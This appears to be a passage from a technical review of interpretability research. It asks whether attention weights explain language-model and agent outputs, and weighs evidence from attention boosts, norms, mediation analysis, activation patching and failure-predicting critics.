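Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length (norm) of each contribution, as in the last column, in BERT, an older model in which every token can attend to every other. BERT gives a lot of attention to the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage. But the more weight a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so separators contributed little, much like attention sinks.

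For ordinary tokens, weight and vector length were almost unrelated (correlation −0.06). In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean. Weights are therefore a reasonable guide to the size of most words' contributions. They overstate the contributions of common words, which had shorter vectors than rare ones. Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match each English word to its German source. The error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms.

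A long contribution does not necessarily help the model choose the right tool. If f(j) for "cancel" were (0, 3), its contribution would be just as long but would not affect the choice. If f(j) were (−3, 0), the contribution would count against the right tool. Weights and norms are never negative, so neither can show that an input counts against an answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input that each measure ranked highest and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer fell, as it should if that input supported the answer. They tested several designs, including two transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that answer questions about images. Raw weights and norms were among the worst measures. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the answer's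 score changes with that weight, did much better.

The same arithmetic shows what a boost does inside one head. Let p be a segment's share of attention, F the weighted average of f(j) over its tokens, and G the same average over all other tokens. The head's output is pF + (1 − p)G. An additive attention bias changes p to p′ but leaves both averages alone, at least in the first biased layer, so the output changes by

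(p′ − p) × (F − G)

In the example, a δ of 2 on "cancel" raises its share of attention from 0.20 to 0.65 and adds 0.45 × (3 − 0.3) = 1.2 to the score of `cancel_event`. A boost has little effect if it moves little attention, or if the segment contains much the same information as the rest of the prompt.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes cases where a model used a word it had been told not to use, and attention weights did not reveal the failure. In the prompts where the pressure to use the word was highest, the mention of the forbidden word received 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over all heads and layers, so a few heads may have differed, but the overall amount of attention did not decide the outcome.

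### Compensation by later layers

Removing a head or layer can understate its importance because later layers may make up for the loss, even though removal seems a more direct test than looking at attention weights. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of an attention layer's effect in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's preferred next token when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let the rest of the model respond.

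On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named player plays, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer should also harm the layers that depend on it. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 in one example, layer 20 contributed more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

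*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same self-repair in several model families when a single head is removed. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and was sometimes larger than the head's own contribution. Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from normalisation. Before scoring the vocabulary, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the others' shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions become larger.

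In the head-masking test by Hong and colleagues, switching off a few heads removed most of the benefit of memory despite any compensation by the remaining heads, which makes the result more convincing. A masking test that finds no effect is much weaker evidence, because another head may have taken over the function of the masked ones.

Later layers may also counteract boosts to attention weights. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added, even in ordinary runs. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Stronger contributions were followed by stronger corrections, so if a boost enlarges one layer's contribution, the next layer may undo part of it. The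 corrections are most pronounced in the first two thirds of the layers, which might help explain why Chen's boosts worked best in the last quarter. This is a guess, because Patrawala and colleagues varied the strength of whole contributions, not attention weights.

### The debate over attention as explanation

The models in the 2019 debate were text classifiers with a simpler design than today's language models. A recurrent network read the text word by word in both directions and produced one hidden state per word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these states, and a small classifier turned the average into an answer, such as whether a film review was positive. People often presented the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the answer.

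Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a model's output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different answer. To test the agreement, they compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. With recurrent networks, the average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and the predicted class. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was between 0.48 and 0.84.

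For the second test, they kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled each text's weights 100 times. The median change in the output was often small, even when one word originally had a large weight. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the adversarial weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 in both cases. For many texts, they found adversarial weights that were very different from the originals. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words seem to determine the positive classifications and shuffling the weights changed the output considerably.

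Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set individual weights to zero and rescaled the rest. On their four datasets, 84% to 90% of decisions did not change when they removed either the largest weight or a random one. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since any of several sentences may be enough to identify a text's topic. They also removed items one after another until the decision changed. In every model whose hidden states included information from context, removing items in order of gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as removing them in order of weight did. Still, the item with the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than a random item did.

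Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that finding a second explanation does not make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for adversarial weights separately for each text, with the rest of the model frozen. Film reviews in one dataset average 179 tokens, and only one output number had to stay the same, so the search's success is not surprising. The search did not show that any trained model would produce such weights.

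The first test gave every word the same weight. On one news dataset, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Such a dataset is a poor test of whether attention explains anything, because the classifier hardly needs attention. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to copy the original model's outputs while using different attention weights. This worked on all four remaining datasets, so Jain and Wallace's central finding held, though the weights could not differ as much as in the frozen models. Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. The table shows its F1 scores.

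| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly useful outside the model that learned them, but the adversarial weights mostly were not. On the full film reviews, the adversarial model scored 0.905, but its weights did much worse in the simple classifier than equal weights did. Presumably its recurrent network had moved the evidence into the hidden states of other words, which the simple classifier had no access to.

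### What carries over to today's models

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trace the difference between attention weights and influence to the recurrent network. Training a classifier does not require the network to keep a word's hidden state close to the word itself, so the attention weight on that state may be a poor measure of the word's influence. One of their remedies is to add the word's original vector to its hidden state.

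Transformers have this remedy built in, because the residual stream carries each token's vector forward, but it is only partial. Attention also mixes information across tokens. This mixing, which attention rollout is designed to trace, brings back the difficulty that Jain and Wallace found with recurrent networks. Information from the prompt can also reach the output indirectly, through later tokens.

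The experiments with swapped weights apply less well to transformers. A recurrent network moves information between words even without attention, which is why equal weights can do nearly as well as learned ones. An ordinary transformer moves information between tokens only through attention, so a tool definition that no later token attends to in any layer cannot affect the answer. Influence therefore requires some attention, though a large weight does not guarantee it.

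Jain and Wallace also kept the hidden states fixed when they changed the attention weights. In a transformer, a change in one layer affects the layers above it, so the effect on the output is harder to predict. An agent also has to produce a whole tool call rather than a single probability, so very different weights are less likely to give the same result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about multiple explanations also applies to agents. For example, if both the user's request and a remembered step contain the right date, the agent could take it from either. Removing the one it used might not change the output. Disagreement between attention weights and gradients is also inconclusive, since Jain and Wallace themselves caution against treating gradients as the ground truth.

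### A bias toward function words

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) tested whether models rely on function words, defined here as articles, prepositions and punctuation, to pass context forward from one to the next. If they do, extra attention to these words should help the models. Dangal and Shakya added a bias δ of up to 2 to the attention logits of function words in every head and layer of four models with up to 3.2 billion parameters.

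Dangal and Shakya report that measured attention to function words rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-1B at a δ of 2. The outcome did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or LLaMA-1B, and it worsened by up to 5.0 points in LLaMA-3B. In OPT-1.3B, it improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and worsened by up to 1.5 points at longer distances. They conclude that function words matter because of what their hidden states contain rather than how much attention they receive.

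It is unclear what these percentage points of "degradation" measure. The paper's only formula for degradation is the fall in attention between a token five places back and one farther away. If the biased runs used the same formula, the experiment changed attention and then measured attention again, so the results don't show whether the models retrieved information better or worse.

The reported rise in attention is also surprisingly small. By the share formula, a δ of 2 multiplies a segment's share by 7.4 / (1 + 6.4p). A rise of only 16% or 24% would require function words to already receive 84% or 78% of the attention, which is unlikely in models where the first token usually receives a large part of it. The formula is exact only for a single head in the first biased layer, but that does not seem enough to explain such a small rise.

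A more likely explanation is that the measurement included words other than function words. The starting value for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, equals the paper's average for all tokens five places back. If function words receive 22% of all attention but 30% of the attention to tokens five places back, a δ of 2 would triple the attention to function words while raising the average over all tokens at that distance by only 21%. In that case, the intervention was much stronger than Dangal and Shakya report.

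The evidence has two other limits, both of which Dangal and Shakya acknowledge. Both LLaMA results come from two random seeds, and they checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although they report outcomes for distances up to 90.

Even a clean null result would mainly count against the relay idea. The formula for a boost implies that extra attention to function words helps only if they contain useful information that the rest of the text lacks. If the model needs a person's name, the boost moves attention from the name to the commas around it. Chen's boost to the correct tool definition was different because the definition contains the tool name the model has to write.

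Dangal and Shakya tested retrieval, but without the bias. They used texts that each contained four invented facts, and counted how often the right name ranked above the three wrong ones (chance is 25%).

| Model | Fall in attention from 5 to 80 tokens back | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84% |
| LLaMA-1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10% |

The gap between OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-1B fits what fading attention would predict, contrary to their argument, since the model whose attention fell least retrieved best. Three models that differ in so many ways can't establish much in either direction, though. OPT-1.3B's results at different lengths support their view better, because its retrieval improved from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80 while its attention fell. But the facts were also farther apart in the longer texts, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

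### When attention weight is a fair proxy

Attention is more informative when the segments are alike, and one reason may be that their value vectors have similar lengths. This is probably true of tool definitions in a shared format, but may not be true of texts as different as Santana and Vico's scrambled and coherent messages. Attention is also a better proxy for influence when only one segment contains what the model needs, because the model cannot get the information elsewhere.

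Checking the ranking by recomputing it with norms takes little computation, because it needs only the attention weights, the value vectors and the matrix W. If the ranking changes, the raw weights were probably reflecting sinks or common words. Multiplying the weights by gradients takes more computation but also shows whether a segment makes a particular output more or less likely.

Removing segments from the prompt, as Hong and colleagues did with parts of each memory, is a stronger check than masking a few heads, because the remaining heads cannot recover information that is no longer there. If the same information appears twice, researchers should also try removing both copies.

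To find out whether attention to the definition of `cancel_event` helps the agent choose that tool, researchers need to measure how the tool's score changes relative to the scores of competing tools. Measuring only whether the agent's output changes isn't enough, because a tool definition can influence a call in other ways, such as by making a similar tool look more suitable.

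## What a successful reweighting shows about the cause of a failure

Suppose researchers boost attention to the definition of `cancel_event`, and the calendar agent that called `delete_reminder` now makes the right call. It is tempting to conclude that the agent failed because it gave the right tool too little attention. That conclusion runs together three claims:

- Repair: boosting attention to the right tool fixes this run.
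- Prevention: the run would have succeeded if attention to the right tool had been higher, at a level the model reaches in ordinary runs.
- Cause: the run failed because attention to the right tool was low.

A successful reweighting shows only that boosting attention can repair the failure, not that low attention caused it. The boost may work only at strengths that never occur in ordinary runs, in which case a normal level of attention would not have prevented the failure. Even if slightly more attention would have prevented it, low attention was the cause only if attention was actually low during the failed run.

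*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) measured the gap between fixing a failure and identifying its cause, using small simulated gene networks with known faults. Language-model agents had to restore each network to health and name the gene or signal at fault. At medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 networks, but Opus named the right fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in 35%. One reason is that changing a gene downstream of the fault can compensate for it. Boosting attention in a language model could likewise compensate for a fault elsewhere.

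Some methods use scores that don't distinguish the step that caused a failure from a later step where it could have been fixed. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries three edits at each candidate step to find the one responsible for an agent's failure. It measures precision as the fraction of flagged steps for which at least one edit turns the failure into a success. A step therefore counts as a correct attribution even if editing it only compensates for an earlier mistake.

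### At least 160 repairs without neglect

Chen's tool-selection results allow a rough count of how often repair and cause come apart. Chen reports, for each model, the share of failures that the boost repaired and the share in which the correct tool received less attention than the wrongly chosen one. Converted to counts, they are:

| Model | Failures | Repaired by the boost | Correct tool got less attention than the chosen one | Repairs without such neglect (minimum) |
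|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 80 | 6 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| All three | 198 | 180 | 20 | 160 |

At most 20 of the 180 repairs were in neglected cases. In the other repairs, at least 160 (89%), the correct tool already had at least as much attention as the chosen one, so the boost must have made up for something else. A broader definition of neglect, which includes every failure where the correct tool did not rank first, covers about 40 failures and still leaves at least 140 repairs in runs without neglect.

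The models made at most about 67 naming errors when they wrote freely, so at least 113 of the 180 repaired failures occurred only under the constrained scoring rule. Raising attention removed these failures even though the scoring rule, rather than low attention, had caused them.

### Could attention be highest and still too low?

Chen's reply is that the correct tool may lead its competitors in attention by too little for the late layers to select it, and the boost then pushes the lead past a threshold. On this account, attention to the correct tool was low relative to what the readout needed.

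This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs an independent estimate of the threshold. Otherwise every run that a boost repairs will be classed as below the threshold, and no result could count against the hypothesis. Researchers could estimate the threshold from half of the tasks, using attention at the last prompt token, and then predict the outcomes of the other half. A single threshold for all tasks is unlikely to work very well, because on BFCL a randomly chosen failure had a higher margin before the choice than a randomly chosen success about a fifth of the time.

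A more direct test would raise δ in small steps on each failed run and record the share of attention at which the choice changes. Suppose `cancel_event` gets 6% of a head's attention in the failed run and 10% to 15% in successful runs with similar requests. A δ of 0.76 raises its share from 6% to 12%. If the agent now picks the right tool, an ordinary amount of attention would have prevented the failure. If the choice changes only at a δ of 4, which raises the share to 78%, the boost is probably compensating for some other problem.

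Chen's constrained runs cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because the smallest positive δ was 4. In the free-writing runs, a δ of 1, which would raise a 6% share to 15%, repaired about 36 names and broke about 17. This is the best evidence for the threshold account, because a change that small may well be within the normal range. But Chen did not run a sham boost of the same strength, so it is unclear how many of the 36 were close decisions that any disturbance could have changed.

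The threshold account also predicts that lowering attention in successful runs to the level of failed ones should make them fail. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, tested both reducing and increasing attention in models that read images. In one task, a model names the fruit in a picture and then solves an unrelated maths puzzle, and its attention to the picture peaks as it writes the fruit's name. Blocking that attention at the peak makes the answer much worse, and boosting attention to the relevant input at the right moment improves performance. Success in these tasks therefore depends on attention at particular moments. But blocking attention completely is a much larger change than lowering it to the level of a failed run, so the result does not show that ordinary failures come from too little attention.

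### Does manipulating attention answer the 2019 objection?

Chen argues that the "attention is not explanation" objection does not apply to these experiments because they manipulate attention. The argument is partly right, because the boosts showed that attention to a tool definition affects the choice of tool, which a correlation could not have established.

The 2019 debate was about whether the attention weights a model used explain the output it gave. Jain and Wallace also manipulated attention, by shuffling the weights and searching for adversarial ones, so manipulation alone doesn't answer their objection. Running the model with new weights shows how sensitive its output is to attention, but not what the original weights contributed.

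Chen found that the correct tool usually got the most attention even in failures. This arguably supports the objection, because in those runs the scoring did not select the tool with the most attention. In the limitations section, Chen more cautiously acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether raw attention is causal.

### Mediation

Mediation analysis gives a more exact way to ask how much of a difference in outcome passes through attention. The request can affect the choice of tool by two routes:

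request → attention weights → choice of tool

request → everything else, such as value vectors and feed-forward layers → choice of tool

Let x₀ be a request on which the agent fails and x₁ a similar request on which it succeeds. Let A(x) be the attention weights that request x normally produces, and let Y(x, a) be the probability of the correct tool when the model processes request x with attention weights a. Then

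total effect = Y(x₁, A(x₁)) − Y(x₀, A(x₀))

indirect effect = Y(x₀, A(x₁)) − Y(x₀, A(x₀))

direct effect = Y(x₁, A(x₀)) − Y(x₀, A(x₀))

The indirect effect is the part that passes through attention. To measure it, researchers keep the failing request and give the model the attention weights from the successful one. These are invented probabilities for the calendar agent:

| | Attention from the failed run | Attention from the successful run |
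|---|---|---|
| Failing request | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Successful request | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The total effect is 0.50, the indirect effect 0.15 and the direct effect 0.30. The remaining 0.05 is an interaction, which appears because the better attention weights help more when the request is also clearer. If we instead start from the successful run and remove the better attention weights, the indirect effect is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, which includes the interaction. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) uses this second version and notes that earlier work used the first, so a reported indirect effect is hard to interpret without its formula.

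Suppose a large boost raises the probability on the failing request from 0.30 to 0.97. This gain of 0.67 is more than the whole difference between the two runs, even though attention accounts for only 0.15 to 0.20 of that difference. The size of a boost's effect is therefore a poor measure of how much attention contributed to a failure.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this method to gender bias in GPT-2 models, with attention heads as the mediators. A typical prompt, given in the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), is "The nurse said that", after which the model may favour "she" or "he". When the researchers intervened on all heads at once, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every model but the smallest. Most of the bias in those models passed through attention, so mediation analysis can also provide evidence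 that attention is a cause.

The effect of a reweighting is harder to interpret when researchers want to credit a single head. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan and Arbour (2026) show that the measured indirect effect of one component depends on the states of the others. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, this made some components look more important than they are and hid others. They prove that this interaction between components grows with the distance between the original and replacement activations, and that it is negligible when the model behaves almost linearly between them. Small, realistic changes to attention are therefore much easier to interpret than large ones.

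### Abnormal states

A large bias can also put the model into a state it never reaches by itself. For example, a δ of 8 can make a head attend almost entirely to one tool definition, whatever the head normally does. Perplexity rose when Xiang boosted a prompt, which is one sign that strong boosts disturb normal processing. A model in such a state may produce the right answer through a process it never normally uses.

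Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small network with three units. It classifies an input as A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Each class has two kinds of input. A standard intervention to turn B into A adds the average difference between the two classes to the network's internal state.

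| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered B, first kind | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered B, second kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention changes the answer to A for both kinds of B. But for the first kind, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would miss it and conclude that the intervention had revealed how the network recognises A.

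They also extended the network to show that an altered state can look harmless in one context and produce a third answer, C, in another. Chen's δ of 8 may have had a similar effect, since it improved the scores of the right names but ruined the calls the models generated freely.

Grant and colleagues tested three common intervention methods on real networks, and all three moved internal states away from their natural distribution. They did not test attention biases. They stress that some of these shifts are harmless, because later layers ignore the difference, and that whether a shift matters depends on the claim. An abnormal state is a serious problem for someone who wants to know why the agent called the wrong tool, but not for someone who only wants it to call the right one.

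A related illusion affects activation patching, which copies part of one run's internal state into another run. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, cites cases Makelov and colleagues found in which patching a direction changes behaviour that does not normally depend on it. Suppose a state has three numbers. The first differs between requests, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the output but is always zero in natural runs. The third normally carries the request. A successful run has (1, 0, 1) and a failed run has (0, 0, 0). Patching the failed state along the diagonal of the first two numbers turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output changes because the second number is no longer zero, even though the third is still wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes more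 generally that an intervention can change a model's behaviour without confirming any account of how the unmodified model works.

Researchers can at least check how abnormal a state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, records the mean μ and covariance Σ of each component's activations a in normal runs and computes the distance

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

It flags altered activations with a distance above 2, and treats them as harmful if they also change the output noticeably. A limit of 2 suits a single number, but for a state made of 1,000 numbers, even normal runs typically have a distance of about 32. Researchers should therefore set the limit using held-out normal runs. For attention, a simpler check is to report how often ordinary runs give the segment at least as large a share as the boosted run does.

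### Exchanging attention between runs

A stronger design uses attention patterns that the model itself produced instead of artificial biases. Researchers copy the attention weights from a successful run into a matched failed run, which keeps its own value vectors. They then copy the failed run's weights into the successful run. These two swaps measure the two versions of the indirect effect defined above.

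Two runs on the same prompt have identical attention up to the last prompt token, apart from rounding, so any difference that early must come from the prompt. To get matched runs, the researchers could change one word of the request, or swap two tool definitions of equal length, and keep the pairs where one version succeeds and the other fails. Both prompts must have the same number of tokens, or the attention weights will not line up.

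If the attention pattern from a successful run repairs a failed run, and the failed run's pattern breaks the successful one, the difference in attention probably explains the difference in outcome. If swapping the patterns changes neither outcome, the cause is more likely to be in the values or later layers. A run that still succeeds with the failed run's pattern may have had a second route to the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions that, in patching generally, a successful patch does not identify a unique cause and a failed one does not prove that a component is irrelevant.

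*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) has good controls for exchanging internal states between runs, although it copies the residual stream rather than attention weights. It copies states in both directions between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt. One control copies a state from a correct run on a different prompt, to test whether any state from a correct run would help. Another copies a state from a different hallucinated run, to test whether any change to the state would have the same effect. The study also resamples each prompt without intervention to measure how often the model gets the answer right anyway.

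The measured effect also depends on the donor, the run that supplies the replacement activations. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied how misleading labels in a prompt's examples can override the correct answer. In Pythia-1B, the researchers replaced the activations of three attention layers with those from a control prompt that had the same question and correctly labelled examples. This helped in 99.7% of cases. Using average activations from many control prompts instead raised the measured recovery by 9.7 percentage points, to 108.1%. A recovery above 100% means that the repaired runs did better than the control runs they were meant to imitate, so averaged donors can exaggerate an effect.

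Copying an attention layer's whole output, as that study did, also transfers the information the heads collected, so a repair does not show that the attention weights were at fault. The same limit applies to *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), which studied an error that appears in one prompt format but not in another. Copying layer 10's attention output from the format without the error fixed it every time, while copying the output of layer 9 or 11 never did. Within layer 10, any eight of the even-numbered heads were enough, but no single head was. These results precisely locate where a repair works, but the error could still start earlier.

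Even attention weights taken from another run can put the model in an abnormal state. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with states that fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of a state at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of one at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from its centre. Similarly, one run's attention weights may never occur together with another run's values. The mismatch should be smaller than with a δ of 8, and matching the prompts more closely will reduce it further.

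### Attribution by the smallest sufficient bias

Two recent methods try to find causal attention directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), turn the additive bias into a way to measure which input tokens matter. Their method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), gives each input token i its own bias αᵢ, which is the same in every head and layer. It then searches for the biases that minimise

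L(α) = −log p(target token | input, α) + λ × the sum of σ(αᵢ) over all tokens

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimisation rewards biases that make the target token likely and penalises large ones. A token that still ends up with a large bias counts as important.

The researchers tested ABO by hiding a password in a long irrelevant text and asking the model for it. The score is the share of importance assigned to the system prompt, the message with the password and the question. With Llama-2-7B and 1,000 tokens of context, ABO scored 42%, the best of six other methods scored 21%, and giving all tokens equal importance scored 7.5%. With 4,000 tokens, the scores were 19%, 7% and 2%. ABO clearly did better than the other methods, but it still assigned most of the importance to irrelevant text. Its ranking is useful even so,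 because when the researchers removed the 95% of tokens ABO ranked lowest, Qwen3-14B still answered 51% of questions about long documents correctly, compared with 36% for the next best method.

The smallest penalty is not the smallest change to attention, because adding the same constant to every bias leaves the softmax unchanged. Subtracting a large constant from all the biases therefore lowers the penalty without affecting the model, and the result depends on where the optimisation starts and stops. More basically, ABO finds tokens that would favour an output if they received more attention. In another test, with three contradictory passwords in the text, a bias towards the second raised its probability from about 14% to 40% and changed the answer. The second password could therefore strongly influence the answer, but this does not explain why the model originally gave the first.

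Zhang and colleagues make this inference from repair to cause in their last experiment. They selected 50 school mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had got wrong, apparently by misreading the question. In one, 20% of 20 dance students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model took 25% of all 20 students and gave the hip-hop share as 55% instead of 60%. Boosting attention to the word "remaining" corrected the answer. Boosts to hand-picked words corrected 45 of the 50 problems, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that attentional oversight caused the errors.

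The result is impressive as a repair, but the researchers do not report how much attention the crucial words received before the boost. The boost may have helped even if the model was already attending to those words, just as underlining a word can help a student who read it but misunderstood the sentence. The researchers also chose the problems and the words knowing what had gone wrong, and they do not report boosting other words or testing the boost on problems the model had solved. A simple next step would be to compare attention to "remaining" in failed and successful attempts at the same problem.

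### Why a head attends where it does

The other method investigates what causes a head's attention. If low attention contributed to a failure, something earlier in the computation made it low. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the information that makes a head attend to a particular token. They try to find the smallest set of earlier components, and the fewest directions in the residual stream, such that the head would not have attended to the token without what those components wrote to those directions.

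The softmax makes this difficult, because a weight depends on the logits of all tokens. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster by Franco and Crovella, describes their substitute, relative attention:

relative attention to a token = its attention logit − the average logit of the other tokens

The method splits this quantity into a sum, with one term for each pair of matching query and key directions. It keeps the few terms that account for the total, then traces them to the earlier heads and layers they came from. It needs only a single run, without a second prompt or a donor.

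However, relative attention can be a poor substitute for the weight. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first token has a relative attention of 1.5 and a weight of 0.67. With logits of 2, 5 and −4, its relative attention is still 1.5, but its weight is only 0.05.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method removes contributions one at a time, recomputes the real attention weight after each removal, and stops when the weight falls below a threshold. They tested it on sentences such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the model should continue with "Ann". In Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 7,086 connections to 215. Most of the connections the earlier method had found were apparently unnecessary for explaining the attention.

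Removing the signals often changed the model's performance on the task but left the residual stream almost the same (cosine similarity near 0.99), so removing them is less likely than a strong boost to put the model in an abnormal state. The tests used short prompts and models of up to 2 billion parameters. For an agent, the method could show which earlier computation made a head attend to `delete_reminder`. Exchanging attention patterns would be a better way to test whether that attention then decided the call.

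### Accurate prediction without prevention

A signal can predict failures very well and still be of little use for preventing them. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the run will fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on steps from tasks it had not seen in training. When it estimated the probability of failure at above 0.6, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. Each run allowed up to 15 actions and three interventions.

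The experiments tested three agents on questions that require several sources (HotPotQA), general assistant tasks (GAIA) and simulated household tasks (ALFWorld). The table shows success rates without the critic, followed by the best result from four versions of the intervention.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
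| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

Intervening helped only where the agents nearly always failed, and there it raised the success rate by at most 2.8 points. On HotPotQA it lowered MiniMax's success rate by more than 25 points. Most of the harm came from intervening itself rather than from the critic's choice of when to intervene. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 51% when the critic chose the moments and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but randomly timed. Nearly all the harm followed interventions in the first two steps, after which the agent often abandoned a right answer it already had.

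Vasudev and colleagues describe the trade-off with the failure rate p, the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d, which is the same as damage:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

An intervention raises the overall success rate only if the failure rate p is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failed tasks it fixes and d is the share of successful tasks it breaks. In a pilot with 50 household tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, r was 12% and d was 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula correctly predicted a gain. The estimate of d is uncertain because it rests on only about five successful tasks per run of the pilot.

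The same rule applies to attention. In Chen's free-writing runs, 7.1% of which failed, the threshold is 5.6% at a δ of 2 (0.04 / (0.67 + 0.04)) and 44% at a δ of 4.

Predicting failures may not be enough to prevent them, partly because a predictor may detect hard tasks rather than mistakes. The critic's 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks, and each step's label was the final outcome of its run. A critic could score well on this test by identifying difficult tasks, but undoing an action does not make a difficult task easier. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) also recommends this comparison, and recommends counting an alarm as useful only if the action it triggers fixes the failure. Both recommendations apply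 equally to attention margins.

Better prediction would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that a perfect critic, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail, would raise success on HotPotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. Running each task twice without intervention and always picking the better result would have raised it by 6.7 to 11.0 points.
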